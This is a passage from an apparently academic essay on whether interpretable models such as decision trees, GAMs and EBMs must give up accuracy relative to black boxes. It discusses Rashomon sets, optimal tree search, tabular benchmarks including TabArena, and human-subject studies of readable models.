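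Noise also directly narrows the gap between models' error rates. Flipping each answer at random with probability $\rho$ multiplies the difference between two error rates by $1-2\rho$. If one model is wrong on 10% of cases and another on 17%, flipping a fifth of the answers narrows the gap from 7 points to 4.2, and the second model enters a five-point Rashomon set. In an experiment on 12 data sets, Semenova and colleagues found that the number of good trees rose on average as they added noise. They say that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets comes mostly from such experiments, without tight theoretical bounds.

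Whether the smaller gap is real depends on the source of the noise. If chance events decide the outcome, the simpler model is only 4.2 points less accurate. But if the noise comes from clerical errors in the test data, the simpler model still makes seven more real mistakes per hundred cases, and the errors make the difference look smaller.

### Where the argument fails

Rudin limits the claim that an accurate simple model often exists to noisy problems. Image recognition has hardly any noise, since a photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so analysts rarely turn to simpler models because of noise, and enormous neural networks dominate. Breiman's error table roughly fits this distinction, since forests helped far more with letters and handwritten digits, where the right answer is rarely in doubt, than with diabetes.

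A simple model can be accurate even when the data lack noise. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, give the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which almost any method does well because the classes are far apart. Simplicity is harder to achieve when a complicated rule determines every answer exactly, as a black box does for its own predictions. Someone who trains a small tree to imitate a forest is fitting noiseless labels and should expect a trade-off between the tree's size and its fidelity to the forest, even if an equally small tree could predict the real outcomes as well as the forest does.

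Language is harder to fit into this scheme. Rudin groups it with images as a non-noisy problem, which makes sense for questions with one right answer. But many different words can follow a text, so predicting the next one is very noisy, and huge networks still do it far better than small models, probably because they have so much training data. The main term in the bound above shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred times as many cases cut it to a tenth and greatly weaken the pressure to simplify. Noise favours simple models when data are limited relative to the complexity of the pattern.

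Even on an ordinary table of noisy medical records, a simple model can be less accurate than a complex one. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) predicted deaths among 24,508 intensive-care patients. A random forest had an AUC of 86.0%, compared with 83.5% for the best GAM. Their GAMs had no two-variable terms, and adding them might have narrowed the difference.

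### Finding the simple model

We can prove that a good small tree exists without knowing how to find it. Standard programs such as CART, which Breiman helped develop in 1984, choose one split at a time and can miss it. Suppose two drugs are safe together but dangerous alone, and half of all patients take each one, independently of the other. A tree with three splits would classify everyone correctly. But neither drug looks useful for the first split, because half the patients are in danger whether or not they take it, so the program may split on something irrelevant.

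Trying every tree is not feasible. A full tree with three levels has seven questions, so with 100 yes/no features there are up to $10^{14}$ ways to fill it in. With four levels there are up to $10^{30}$. Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that finding the optimal tree is NP-hard.

Once the first question is fixed, the best subtree for the "yes" group doesn't depend on the best subtree for the "no" group, so modern solvers can save work by finding each separately. They also store the answers in case another order of questions leads to the same group, and skip any branch that cannot beat the best tree found so far.

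In *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) cite comparisons in which optimal trees beat greedy ones by 1–2 percentage points on average, and by up to 10 on some data sets. They say exact solvers can handle medium-sized data sets with tens of features and shallow trees. Their own method searches thoroughly near the top of the tree and chooses splits greedily near the leaves, where a poor choice does less harm. It runs over 100 times faster than exact solvers with a negligible loss in performance.

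Exact search has also become faster. In *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, Tu and Fan (2026) made an existing solver up to 121 times faster by merging records that are identical on the features under consideration. To reach deeper trees, they search a small, changing set of features. The resulting tree can be optimal for those features, but it is not generally guaranteed to be optimal for the full set.

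Numerical inputs such as age add to the difficulty, because each possible cut-off is a separate question. According to *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (2025), an earlier solver built for such inputs struggles with trees deeper than three levels. Most solvers therefore need a list of yes/no questions in advance. Babbar and colleagues use a tree ensemble, which is a black box, to help choose the cut-offs for the readable model.

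A search for an optimal tree may be useful even if it doesn't finish. *Experiments with Optimal Model Trees* (2025) studied trees with a small model in each leaf instead of a constant. The solver ran out of time on almost every tree with two or three splits, but the trees it had found by then were still competitive with those from other methods. Even a finished search only guarantees that a tree is optimal on the training data.

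### Did Breiman mean something else by "simple"?

Rudin thinks Breiman saw a trade-off because the simple models of the time were too limited. A linear model changes its prediction by the same amount for every extra year of age, but the risk of rearrest falls and then levels off. A GAM can follow that curve and still fit on a page. Rudin also objects that Breiman judged decision trees by CART's performance. Rudin and colleagues report that CART rarely finds a tree in the Rashomon set, even after many runs on different subsamples.

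Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, raised a similar objection to Breiman at the time. He found that every model with 27 to 36 variables performed the same on test data. A readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that the company's method was an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm.

A later data set from the same company, now called FICO, supports Hoadley. The company released it for a competition to explain black boxes that predict loan defaults. In 8.1 seconds, a solver found a decision tree with seven leaves that was right about 72% of the time, about as often as boosted trees and an eight-layer neural network. But both examples come from credit scoring, so wider benchmarks are needed to show how common the pattern is.

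Better search alone probably doesn't close the accuracy gap Breiman reported between single trees and forests. Across the ten data sets in his 2001 table, forests beat CART by about five percentage points on average, while optimal trees typically gain one or two over CART. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different data sets and tree sizes, but it suggests that Rudin's case depends heavily on other readable models, such as GAMs and scoring systems, which can add up many small effects.

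### Many simple models, many stories

When many models are about equally accurate, a simple one is likely to be among them, but it is also risky to interpret any one of them as a description of the world. On the FICO data, Rudin and colleagues scrambled one variable at a time to see how much each model relied on it. Scrambling an outside estimate of the applicant's risk raised the error of boosted trees by 18%, but logistic regression's by only 2%. Scrambling the share of available credit in use raised the error of logistic regression by 23% and had no effect on a readable two-layer model, which was slightly more accurate.

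Readable models of the same type can differ just as much. Chang and colleagues fitted several kinds of GAM to the records of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict reoffending. Three of them had AUCs between 74.2% and 74.5%. In one, a GAM made of smooth spline curves, race had a strong effect and risk rose steeply with a defendant's length of stay. Race had almost no effect in the second model, and length of stay had no effect in the third.

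Much of this comes from how each program divides credit between correlated variables. An ordinary EBM updates every variable in turn, so each gets a share of the credit. The GAM with almost no effect of race was an EBM altered to use the most useful variable at every step, which can shift credit from weaker variables to stronger ones. A flat curve for race therefore doesn't show that the predictions are unrelated to race, since other variables can carry the same information.

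Rudin and colleagues recommend computing the whole Rashomon set and letting people choose from it. Programs can now compute the set for small trees, GAMs and scoring systems, and an interactive display lets users browse the 1,365 best trees for the Broward County data. A court could reject every tree in which an additional prior arrest lowers the predicted risk. Choosing this way helps users find a model that agrees with what they already know, but it can't show which of the remaining models gives the true explanation.

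Chang and colleagues tested whether GAMs recover true patterns by generating artificial outcomes from known curves while keeping the patients' real measurements. Each program tended to do best when the true curves were the kind it produces. Splines fitted smooth curves well but jagged ones badly. EBMs produced sudden changes in the blood pressure curve, including a jump at 225 and a drop at 175, even when the true curve was smooth.

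The EBM trained on real deaths had shown similar dips near 175, 200 and 225, which Chang and colleagues attribute to doctors treating patients more aggressively above round-number thresholds. They may be right, but the artificial data show that an EBM can produce such features without any change in treatment. Their explanation for a drop in another curve, at an oxygen measurement of 332, is better supported. The hospital's data had many missing values for that measurement, mostly from healthier patients, and someone had filled them in with the average, 332.

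## What comparisons of interpretable and black-box models have measured

If accurate simple models often exist for noisy tabular data, comparisons across many such datasets should find only small accuracy gaps between interpretable models and black boxes. Several studies have found this, at least when the black box is an ensemble of boosted trees. Interpretable models compare less well with black boxes on text, and on the main public leaderboard for tabular data, where pretrained neural networks now hold the top places.

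### How much accuracy readable models give up on tables

The statistician David Hand made an early version of this case in 2006, in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*. Hand argued that a simple classifier usually captures most of the possible improvement over guessing, so later refinements add little. We can express this as a share:

$$\frac{\text{simple model's score} - \text{score from guessing}}{\text{best model's score} - \text{score from guessing}}.$$

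If guessing is right 50% of the time, a simple model 80% and a complex one 83%, the simple model's improvement over guessing is 30 percentage points, or 91% of the complex model's 33-point improvement.

In 2022, Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues compared five GAMs with six traditional models and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability, according to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Several of the same researchers reached the same conclusion in a larger study, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven GAMs and seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned every model with cross-validation, which took 68,500 runs, or about 245 for each pairing of a model and a dataset.

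A few datasets on which a GAM ties with the best black box are enough to refute a strict trade-off, even if GAMs do slightly worse on most of the others. The experiments are older than the publication date suggests, since a preprint by Kruschel and colleagues reported the same number of runs in September 2024.

Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, measures the size of the gaps on 40 yes/no prediction tasks. Of these, 24 use real data on subjects such as credit, marketing and health, and 16 use artificial data with a known rule. The study compares two programs for boosted trees, LightGBM and XGBoost, with an EBM, RuleFit and two versions of a new method called IAIML.

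IAIML looks for pairs of variables that predict the outcome together, even if neither does so alone. IAIML-R then includes those variables in a search for short patterns, such as "high glucose and low insulin". IAIML-A instead adds terms such as the product or difference of the two variables. Both versions end with a small logistic regression. Krishnamoorthy chose every model's settings by cross-validation on the training data alone.

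| Model | AUC, 24 real tasks | AUC, all 40 tasks | Pieces in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.9094 | 0.9174 | 3,415 |
| EBM | 0.9080 | 0.9188 | 3,273 |
| XGBoost | 0.9079 | 0.9168 | 1,708 |
| RuleFit | 0.9003 | 0.9118 | 131 |
| IAIML-R | 0.9002 | 0.9105 | 122 |
| IAIML-A | 0.8980 | 0.9048 | 120 |

The last column is an average over all 40 tasks. It counts leaves for the boosted trees, look-up table entries for the EBM, and rules, patterns or other terms for the rest.

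On real data, the EBM's AUC is 0.0014 below LightGBM's. The three compact models are about 0.01 below LightGBM, and RuleFit still achieves 98% of LightGBM's improvement over guessing (an AUC of 0.5). The EBM ranks first across all 40 tasks because of the artificial ones, many of which suit its pair terms. Krishnamoorthy also tested IAIML-A against each of the other five models, and only the EBM's lead over it was statistically significant.

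### Large losses inside a small average

IAIML-A scores an average of 1.4 AUC points below the EBM across all 40 tasks (a point is 0.01). That average could come from losing 1.4 points on every task, or from losing nothing on 38 tasks and 28 points on each of the other two. In the second case, the average would greatly understate the loss for a user whose data resembled one of those two tasks.

Krishnamoorthy's results include a drop of about this size on an artificial task that follows a rule in modular arithmetic. IAIML-R scored 0.997 on it, but IAIML-A scored 0.710, because no sum, difference or product of the two variables turns a wrap-around rule into something a linear model can use. This gap lowers IAIML-A's average over the 40 tasks by 0.0072. That average is only 0.0057 below IAIML-R's, so without this task IAIML-A would have been slightly ahead. IAIML-A beat IAIML-R on 17 tasks,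 lost on 14 and tied on nine.

Black-box models can do poorly too. In another artificial task, the outcome depends on two pairs of variables hidden among 100. IAIML-A scored 0.960 and the EBM 0.956, while XGBoost scored 0.881 and LightGBM 0.870. Boosted trees choose one split at a time, so they can miss such pairs. RuleFit, which takes its rules from a tree ensemble, did about as badly, with 0.878. On a task where the outcome depends on groups of three variables, all six models scored close to chance.

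These examples are artificial, and Krishnamoorthy designed some to favour IAIML and others to make it fail. They still show why a hospital shouldn't choose a model by its average accuracy on other people's data. It can train an EBM and a boosted ensemble on its own records in minutes and compare their accuracy.

### The choice of readable model

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* covers far more data, with 137 regression tables and 79 yes/no classification tables, but it compares readable models only with each other, so it can't measure what anyone loses by giving up a black box. Its sixteen methods include nine for regression and seven for classification, with four counted in both. The researchers tried up to 50 settings for each method on each table, then scored regression by $R^2$ and classification by F1.

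In regression, the readable models differed considerably. EBMs did best, but their lead over symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was not statistically significant. Ordinary linear regression was near the bottom. In classification, EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes, which treats the variables as independent within each class, was clearly worst. The others had no consistent order.

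The regression results suggest one reason studies of the trade-off disagree. A researcher who tests linear regression as the only interpretable model will usually find a larger accuracy gap than one who uses an EBM.

The study also compared ordinary decision trees, grown one split at a time, with trees from GOSDT, which searches for an optimal tree. The GOSDT trees were much smaller but predicted slightly worse, and they took about 100 times as long to train. GOSDT's objective penalizes size, so it can give up some accuracy for a smaller tree. This may explain why the result differs from the gain of one or two percentage points that Babbar and colleagues cite for optimal trees.

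### Star ratings from review text

A table's columns usually have a meaning before training, but a text model has to learn which combinations of words matter, so interpretable models may lose more accuracy on text. Atrey, Brundage and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off* by predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews. They used 10,000 reviews from each of four product categories, with equal numbers of each rating from one to five, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

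The table gives the average accuracy over the four categories for five of the 26 models they tried. The logistic regression and the neural network both received a list of word weights for each review, with less weight on words common in all reviews.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| VADER, a fixed list of words with sentiment scores | 28.4% |
| Logistic regression on word weights | 50.5% |
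| Neural network on word weights | 50.8% |
| BERT, a pretrained language model | 54.6% |
| Logistic regression on word weights and BERT's score | 55.4% |

Replacing logistic regression with a neural network barely improved the score, because both had the same inputs. BERT gained four points, presumably in part because it uses word order. "Good, not just cheap" and "not good, just cheap" contain the same words, so a model that ignores word order must give them the same rating.

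Atrey and colleagues describe a general trend of accuracy rising as interpretability falls, with many exceptions. But some of BERT's lead may come from extra data, because the version they used had already learned from other product reviews. VADER, at the interpretable end of their scale, was designed for social media and learned nothing from the star ratings. The trade-off is hard to see among the models trained on the same reviews and the same word weights. By Hand's measure, logistic regression achieves 88% of BERT's improvement over guessing.

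The most accurate model in the table has a readable last step, but one of its inputs is BERT's score. A user could see how much that score raised the prediction, but not why BERT produced that score.

### Foundation models at the top of TabArena

Pretraining has now also changed the comparison on tables. A tabular foundation model is a transformer trained on millions of tables, most or all of them artificial. An analyst gives it the labelled rows of a new table and the rows to predict, and it makes the predictions by in-context learning, which means it uses the labelled rows as examples without changing its weights.

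*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how one such model gets its training data. A program draws a random causal graph, computes each variable from its causes with a random function, keeps some variables as columns and picks one as the target. The first stage of training uses 500,000 batches of 64 tables, or 32 million tables. Although each table comes from an explicit causal graph, the trained model returns only predictions, so users have nothing to compare a causal theory with.

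The main public ranking of such models is *TabArena*. To build it, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. The rejected data sets included duplicates, artificial data and tables where a random split would be misleading. They tested most models with a default configuration and 200 random ones, allowing up to an hour for each configuration on each split of the data.

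TabArena ranks models by Elo rating, a system that comes from chess. One model beats another on a data set if its error is lower. If model A's rating is $d$ points above model B's, the expected share of wins for A is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}.$$

The scale assigns 1,000 points to a random forest with default settings. The table's ratings for the top entries are from November 2026, as reported in *Tabra Blends* (Jia and Wang, 2026). Its ratings for older methods are from June 2026, and Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* copied them from the leaderboard. The last column is calculated from the formula.

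| Entry | Elo | Expected wins against default forest |
|---|---|---|
| Blend of Kumo and LimiX-2 (November) | 2,064 | 99.8% |
| LimiX-2 (November) | 2,018 | 99.7% |
| Kumo Tabular Large (November) | 1,996 | 99.7% |
| LightGBM (June) | about 1,430 | 92% |
| EBM (June) | 1,272 | 83% |
| Tuned random forests (June) | 1,171 | 73% |
| Linear models (June) | 962 | 45% |

Ratings shift a little with the set of competitors. LimiX-2 is about 20 points lower in *Seldon TFM family* (2026), for example, but the gaps here are far larger. EBMs beat tuned random forests more often than they lose to them, which is a good result for a readable model. LightGBM should beat an EBM about seven times in ten. LimiX-2 is rated roughly 750 points above the EBM, so the EBM would win only about once in 75 comparisons with it, and a linear model about once in 440.

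### Winning often and winning by a lot

An Elo rating depends on how often a model wins, not on how large its margins are. If one model had an AUC of 0.901 on every table and another had 0.900, the first would win every time.

At the top of the ranking, Jia and Wang's blend is rated 45 points above LimiX-2 but has the lower error on only 27 of the 51 tables, and its error is 0.10% lower on average. Its higher rating comes from beating the remaining models slightly more often. The blend is rated 142 points above the reduced version of LimiX-2 it contains, but its error is only 2.4% lower. Cutting the distance to a perfect score by 2.4% would raise an AUC of 0.900 to 0.902.

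So the EBM's rating is strong evidence that a foundation model will usually predict better, but weak evidence of how much accuracy a user would lose by choosing the EBM. Improvability, which TabArena also reports, measures that loss better. evaluma's *Distance from the Best* defines it as the average percentage by which a model would have to cut its error to match the best model on each data set. A model with an error of 0.10 where the best has 0.09 has an improvability of 10% on that data set.

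The blend's gain follows the rule for squared error that Krogh and Vedelsby found in 1994. Jia and Wang averaged the predictions of a small version of Kumo with those of the reduced LimiX-2. Disagreement between the two lowered squared error by 1.24%, while LimiX-2's greater error raised it by 0.16%, for a net reduction of 1.08%. Averaging the small Kumo with a larger and more accurate Kumo lowered it by only 0.24%, because the two made nearly the same mistakes. The highest-rated model in the table is an ensemble whose members are also hard to interpret.

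Ensembling also complicates the entries for readable models. TabArena's standard procedure averages eight copies of a model trained on different parts of the data, and its strongest entries also average models with different settings. An average of EBMs is still a sum of curves if the program averages their log-odds, but generally not if it averages their probabilities. Models with different settings can also have different pair terms. Someone who wants a single EBM to print and check may therefore get slightly less accuracy than the leaderboard shows.

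### A linear formula for each case

Some researchers now try to get a readable prediction out of a foundation model. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, present a method called TICL³, which works as follows:

1. A foundation model, TabICLv2, predicts the class probabilities for every training case without seeing that case's label.
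2. The program fits one linear model to those predictions, using the original columns as inputs.
3. For a new case, it finds the training cases that TabICLv2 represents most similarly.
4. It fits a second linear model to the errors that the first one makes on those similar cases.
5. It adds the two models' weights together and uses the resulting linear formula to make the prediction.

Suppose the shared weight on blood pressure is 0.002 per unit and the local correction adds 0.004. For a patient whose blood pressure is 20 units above average, the formula adds exactly $20 \times 0.006 = 0.12$ to the risk score.

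Across 386 classification tests drawn from several benchmarks, TICL³ was 1.1 percentage points behind TabICLv2. It beat CatBoost, another program for boosted trees, in 266 tests (69%), which is impressive for a linear formula. The gap to the best foundation models may be larger, because TabICLv2 had a rating of only 1,569 in November.

Whether TICL³ counts as interpretable depends on how much of the process a person needs to follow. The final sum is easy to check, but Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions don't show how a patient's features affected the choice of similar cases or the fitted weights. The next patient may get a different weight on blood pressure for reasons that can't be seen inside the transformer. A doctor can review a whole EBM in advance but can't do the same with TICL³, because it creates a new formula for each patient. A second version of TICL³ fits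 a set of regional formulas beforehand and blends them for each case, so a reviewer would have fixed formulas to inspect.

### Putting a number on interpretability

To plot accuracy against interpretability, researchers need a score for interpretability, and the choice of score can create or remove a trade-off. Atrey and colleagues asked 20 experts to rate each type of model from 1 to 5 for simplicity, transparency and explainability, with 5 the hardest to interpret. They then combined the ratings with the number of parameters:

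$$0.2\left(\frac{\text{simplicity}}{\text{max}} + \frac{\text{transparency}}{\text{max}} + \frac{\text{explainability}}{\text{max}}\right) + 0.4\,\frac{\text{parameters}}{\text{max}},$$

where "max" is the highest value that any model received. Higher scores mean less interpretable models. Logistic regression scored 0.22, the neural network 0.57 and BERT 1.00.

Most of the difference between the scores of BERT and the neural network comes from the parameter term. BERT has 183.7 million parameters, which add 0.4 to its score, while the neural network's 67,845 add about 0.0001. However, the experts rated the two models as nearly equally hard to interpret.

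A combined model's score is the sum of its parts' scores, which leads to odd results. A neural network that reads lists of numbers representing words scores $0.57 + 0.75 = 1.32$, so it counts as less interpretable than BERT, but it was right only 42% of the time on average. Some exceptions to the trend may therefore come from adding the scores.

By Krishnamoorthy's count of pieces, an EBM is about as complex as LightGBM and nearly twice as complex as XGBoost, although a person can view the EBM's thousands of entries as a few dozen graphs and can't do the same for the leaves of a boosted ensemble. If we accept the EBM as readable, using a readable model lowers AUC on the real tasks by 0.0014. If we require a model with only about 130 pieces, the loss in the same experiment is 0.009, more than six times as much. The count of 130 also makes RuleFit look simpler than it is compared with IAIML,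 since RuleFit's rules typically have three or four conditions each and IAIML's patterns have at most two.

Schneider, Bischl and Thomas score any model, whatever its type, by how few features it uses, how few interactions it has between them, and how few of its effects change direction. A boosted ensemble with five features, no interactions, and effects that each only rise or only fall would therefore count as highly interpretable. That seems reasonable, because its trees add up to five simple curves.

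*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* takes the most cautious approach and scores complexity only within a model family, counting non-zero weights for linear models and nodes for trees. It notes that criteria used by Kruschel and colleagues surprisingly ranked decision trees low on interpretability. Within-family scores can't produce a single curve of accuracy against interpretability, but such a curve may not mean much when it mixes parameter counts, opinions and numbers of leaves.

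### Why the results differ

The studies disagree even when they define interpretable the same way. EBMs perform about as well as boosted trees in Krishnamoorthy's experiment but clearly worse than LightGBM on TabArena. Tuning may explain part of this difference. Krishnamoorthy's search for LightGBM settings took an average of eight seconds per training set, far less than TabArena allows. Erickson and colleagues found that neural networks caught up with boosted trees when they had more time and could average several settings, so a longer search may change the ranking from a short one.

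A limited search can also hurt readable models. An earlier study found that IGANN, a GAM built from small neural networks, could outperform EBMs, particularly on tables that were small or had few variables. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that EBMs were often better, and attributed the difference to the earlier study's settings, which turned off the EBM's pair terms.

The studies also use different data. A third of Krishnamoorthy's real tables have 1,000 rows or fewer, and one has only 155. On three of these small tables, the better of the two IAIML versions beat every other model by 0.5 to 1 AUC points. Small samples tend to favour compact models, but differences this small on a few hundred patients could easily be due to chance. Picking the better of two versions after seeing the results also gives IAIML an advantage.

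Results on artificial data can differ from results on real data. In 2021 simulations by Scholz and Wimmer, predicting from the most similar past cases worked well on small data sets with many variables, but it worked badly on real data sets of this kind in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*.

Which black-box model performs best also depends on the dataset. In *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, mindfulmodeler recommends foundation models for fairly small classification tables with few categorical columns, and boosted trees for tables with many categorical columns or for yes/no tasks with more than about 44,000 rows. These rules of thumb come from a benchmark that didn't include logistic regression, and newer foundation models may have changed the thresholds.

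TabArena leaves out data where time order matters, so its rankings are weak evidence of how well a model trained on this year's patients will predict outcomes for next year's. A newer benchmark, BeyondArena, includes such data, along with tables where related cases must be kept together in either the training set or the test set. Cheng and colleagues report that foundation models such as Kumo also lead on BeyondArena for regression. This is some evidence that their advantage doesn't depend entirely on random splits.

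Noise should narrow the accuracy gaps between interpretable and black-box models, as Semenova and colleagues argue, but it doesn't always remove them. Star ratings are very noisy because people who write similar reviews often choose different ratings. No model in Atrey and colleagues' study predicted them with 60% accuracy, but BERT still beat logistic regression in all four categories.

Pretraining may also weaken the argument that noise makes simple models competitive on tabular data. That argument depends on a complex model having to learn everything from a limited number of noisy cases. A tabular foundation model applies what it learned from millions of other tables to a new one without adjusting its weights. Erickson and colleagues found that such models did especially well on smaller data sets, where simple models should be most competitive if the noise argument holds.

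## What a readable model is worth to the people who use it

A hospital that gives up 0.001 of AUC to use an EBM loses very little. But if a black box would be right about one more patient in every hundred, the readable model has to make up for that by helping people, for example, to catch its mistakes or explain its decisions to patients. Researchers have measured these benefits much less often than accuracy.

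### Two ways out of the dilemma

For Grote and Buchholz, a trade-off exists only when no model satisfies both aims and neither option is clearly better. An analyst can avoid the trade-off by showing that either condition fails.

The first condition isn't met when a readable model is as accurate as the best black box. For example, Rudin's list of three rules predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a complicated proprietary program that US courts use. This may be common for tabular data. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* describes a comparison on nearly 100 data sets in which a readable model was no less accurate than a black box on almost 70% of them.

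The second condition fails when one aim clearly matters more. AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, is opaque, and scientists would like to understand how proteins fold. But they are far from that understanding, and they can treat each predicted shape as a hypothesis to test in the laboratory. A wrong prediction may waste an experiment, while a readable model that predicts poorly would be of little use. Grote and Buchholz conclude that accuracy should take priority here, at least for now.

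Medical images are harder, because a wrong diagnosis can harm a patient and doctors need to know when to distrust the model. Grote and Buchholz cite a network that classifies breast masses by comparing parts of a mammogram with typical examples it has learned. It shows the doctor which areas it used and how closely they match the examples, and its accuracy is close to the best available. They admit that this changes what "interpretable" means, because a doctor can judge whether the comparison makes sense, but a deep network still computes the similarity.

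### Do values have to settle it?

Many philosophers think that such choices also depend on moral and social values. In *On Predicting Recidivism*, Biddle (2020) argues that designing a machine-learning system involves trade-offs that reflect values, as human decisions do. As Grote and Buchholz describe this view, choosing between accuracy and interpretability is one of several points at which developers must make a value judgement.

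Grote and Buchholz reply that better modelling choices can often remove the conflict. If a three-rule list predicts as well as COMPAS, nobody has to decide how much accuracy to give up so that the defendant can have an explanation. They accept that some cases may have no such solution.

This seems right, but a good deal still depends on values. Suppose two models each make 300 errors per 1,000 defendants. One wrongly labels 200 people dangerous and misses 100 who reoffend, while the other wrongly labels 100 and misses 200. They are equally accurate, so choosing between them means judging which mistake is worse. Deciding that prediction matters more than understanding is also a judgement about what a project is for. Many people would object to that judgement in prison sentencing, though few would when the task is predicting protein shapes.

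### The case for opaque tools in medicine

Defenders of black boxes in medicine argue that doctors should be willing to use an accurate tool that nobody can explain, because they already use such drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. On this view, a hospital should put careful testing ahead of explanation, and choosing a less accurate model means missing more diagnoses.

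The comparison with drugs is a good argument for testing, but it requires more than a test on held-out records. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, whereas held-out records show only whether the model predicts what happened under existing care. The model that rated asthma as protective would have passed that test. An equivalent trial would compare patients whose doctors used the model with patients whose doctors did not. If an opaque tool did better in such a trial, the case for using it would be strong. Without such a trial, reading the model is one of the few ways to notice that an accurate prediction would lead to a bad decision.

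### Fifty errors in ten thousand decisions

Suppose a readable model is right half a percentage point less often than a black box. Over 10,000 decisions, it makes $0.005 \times 10{,}000 = 50$ more errors. If all errors are equally bad, the readable model gives better results only if its users catch over 50 more errors than they would with the black box.

Reviewers can more easily make up for a readable model's lower accuracy when there are more errors to catch. Suppose the readable model makes 50 more errors than the black box in 10,000 cases, and reviewers catch 10% of the black box's errors. If the black box is right 90% of the time, it makes 1,000 errors and the readable model makes 1,050. Reviewers catch 100 of the black box's errors, so they must catch more than 150 of the readable model's, or just over 14%, to leave fewer uncorrected. If the black box is right 99% of the time, the two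 models make 100 and 150 errors. Reviewers catch 10 of the black box's errors, so they must catch more than 60 of the readable model's, or over 40%.

Reviewers also overrule predictions that were correct. The full condition is

$$\text{extra errors caught} - \text{extra correct predictions overruled} > 50.$$

In the first example, the readable model makes 8,950 correct predictions. If people overrule an additional 1% of these because they can read the model, they introduce about 90 new errors and have to catch about 140 of the model's mistakes to make up for it.

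Grote and Buchholz say that an expert with a readable model might beat a more accurate black box in this way, but they doubt that the evidence supports this yet.

### Apartment prices and extra bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides some of the most direct evidence, from four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, designed to isolate the effect of readability. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear regression that used either two features or eight. Some saw its weights, such as \$350,000 per bathroom and \$1,000 per square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same prediction for all but one of the apartments, so differences in behaviour came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

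People who saw the weights of the two-feature model could better work out what it would predict, so it was more simulatable in Lipton's sense. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box. On ordinary apartments, people with any model estimated prices more accurately than people without one, but on average they would have done better by accepting the model's price.

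The researchers also tested whether people could catch a large mistake by the model. One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added \$700,000 for the two extra bathrooms without accounting for how unusual that layout is. People who saw the model's weights could see where the \$700,000 came from, yet in the first experiment they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw a black box. The second experiment, which scaled prices down to typical US levels, had the same result.

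In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and the groups did not differ significantly. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people again corrected the model less if they saw its weights. The warning essentially eliminated this difference.

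Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights overloaded people with information, so they failed to notice the strange apartment. Anchoring may also have contributed in the first two experiments, which asked people to guess the model's prediction before giving their own price. Those who guessed well started from a number that was too high. The fourth experiment dropped that step and the difference remained, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation.

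In three of the four experiments, people corrected large mistakes less when the model was readable. Readability would have to increase such corrections to make up for any loss of accuracy. Grote and Buchholz warn against applying such results directly to hospitals or courts. The participants were not experts, had little at stake, and had never used the model before, so the overload might fade with practice. The experiments also suggest two easy remedies that don't depend on expertise: having people judge the case before they see the model, and flagging unusual cases.

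### Reading the model once

The researchers benefited more from the model's readability than their participants did. They could see from the large weight on bathrooms that the model would overprice apartments with too many bathrooms, and they used this to design their test cases. They note that this would have been harder with a black box.

A developer who inspects a model before release can correct a fault once for every future case, without relying on users to stay alert. If one bad rule causes 60 errors per 10,000 decisions, deleting it more than offsets the 50 errors added by a half-point loss of accuracy, provided the repair doesn't create new errors. Inspection can also reveal faults like the asthma pattern, which a comparison of test accuracy would miss. The apartment experiments provide little evidence about this benefit because the participants couldn't change the model.

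### Evidence from later studies

A fair comparison should also pair the black box with a post-hoc explanation. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions. If so, a readable model has less of an advantage. But Rosenberger and colleagues cite two reviews, from 2022 and 2024, which conclude that improvements in people's performance cannot be credited to the explanations. They also cite work that found benefits when researchers tailored the explanation to the user and the task.

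Rosenberger and colleagues tried tailoring the model to the user. In an online experiment, 108 people played managers at a fictional bicycle-rental company and drew business lessons from an EBM's curves. For one group, a program learned from each person's responses which of 92 similarly accurate EBMs to show. People ended up with different models, but personalisation didn't significantly change the quality of their insights or how well they thought they understood the model. Both groups reported a strong understanding, but that is weak evidence that they would catch a mistake. A 2024 study described by Grote and Buchholz found that people using interpretable models became overconfident in predictions that were obviously wrong.

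### What cost experts choose

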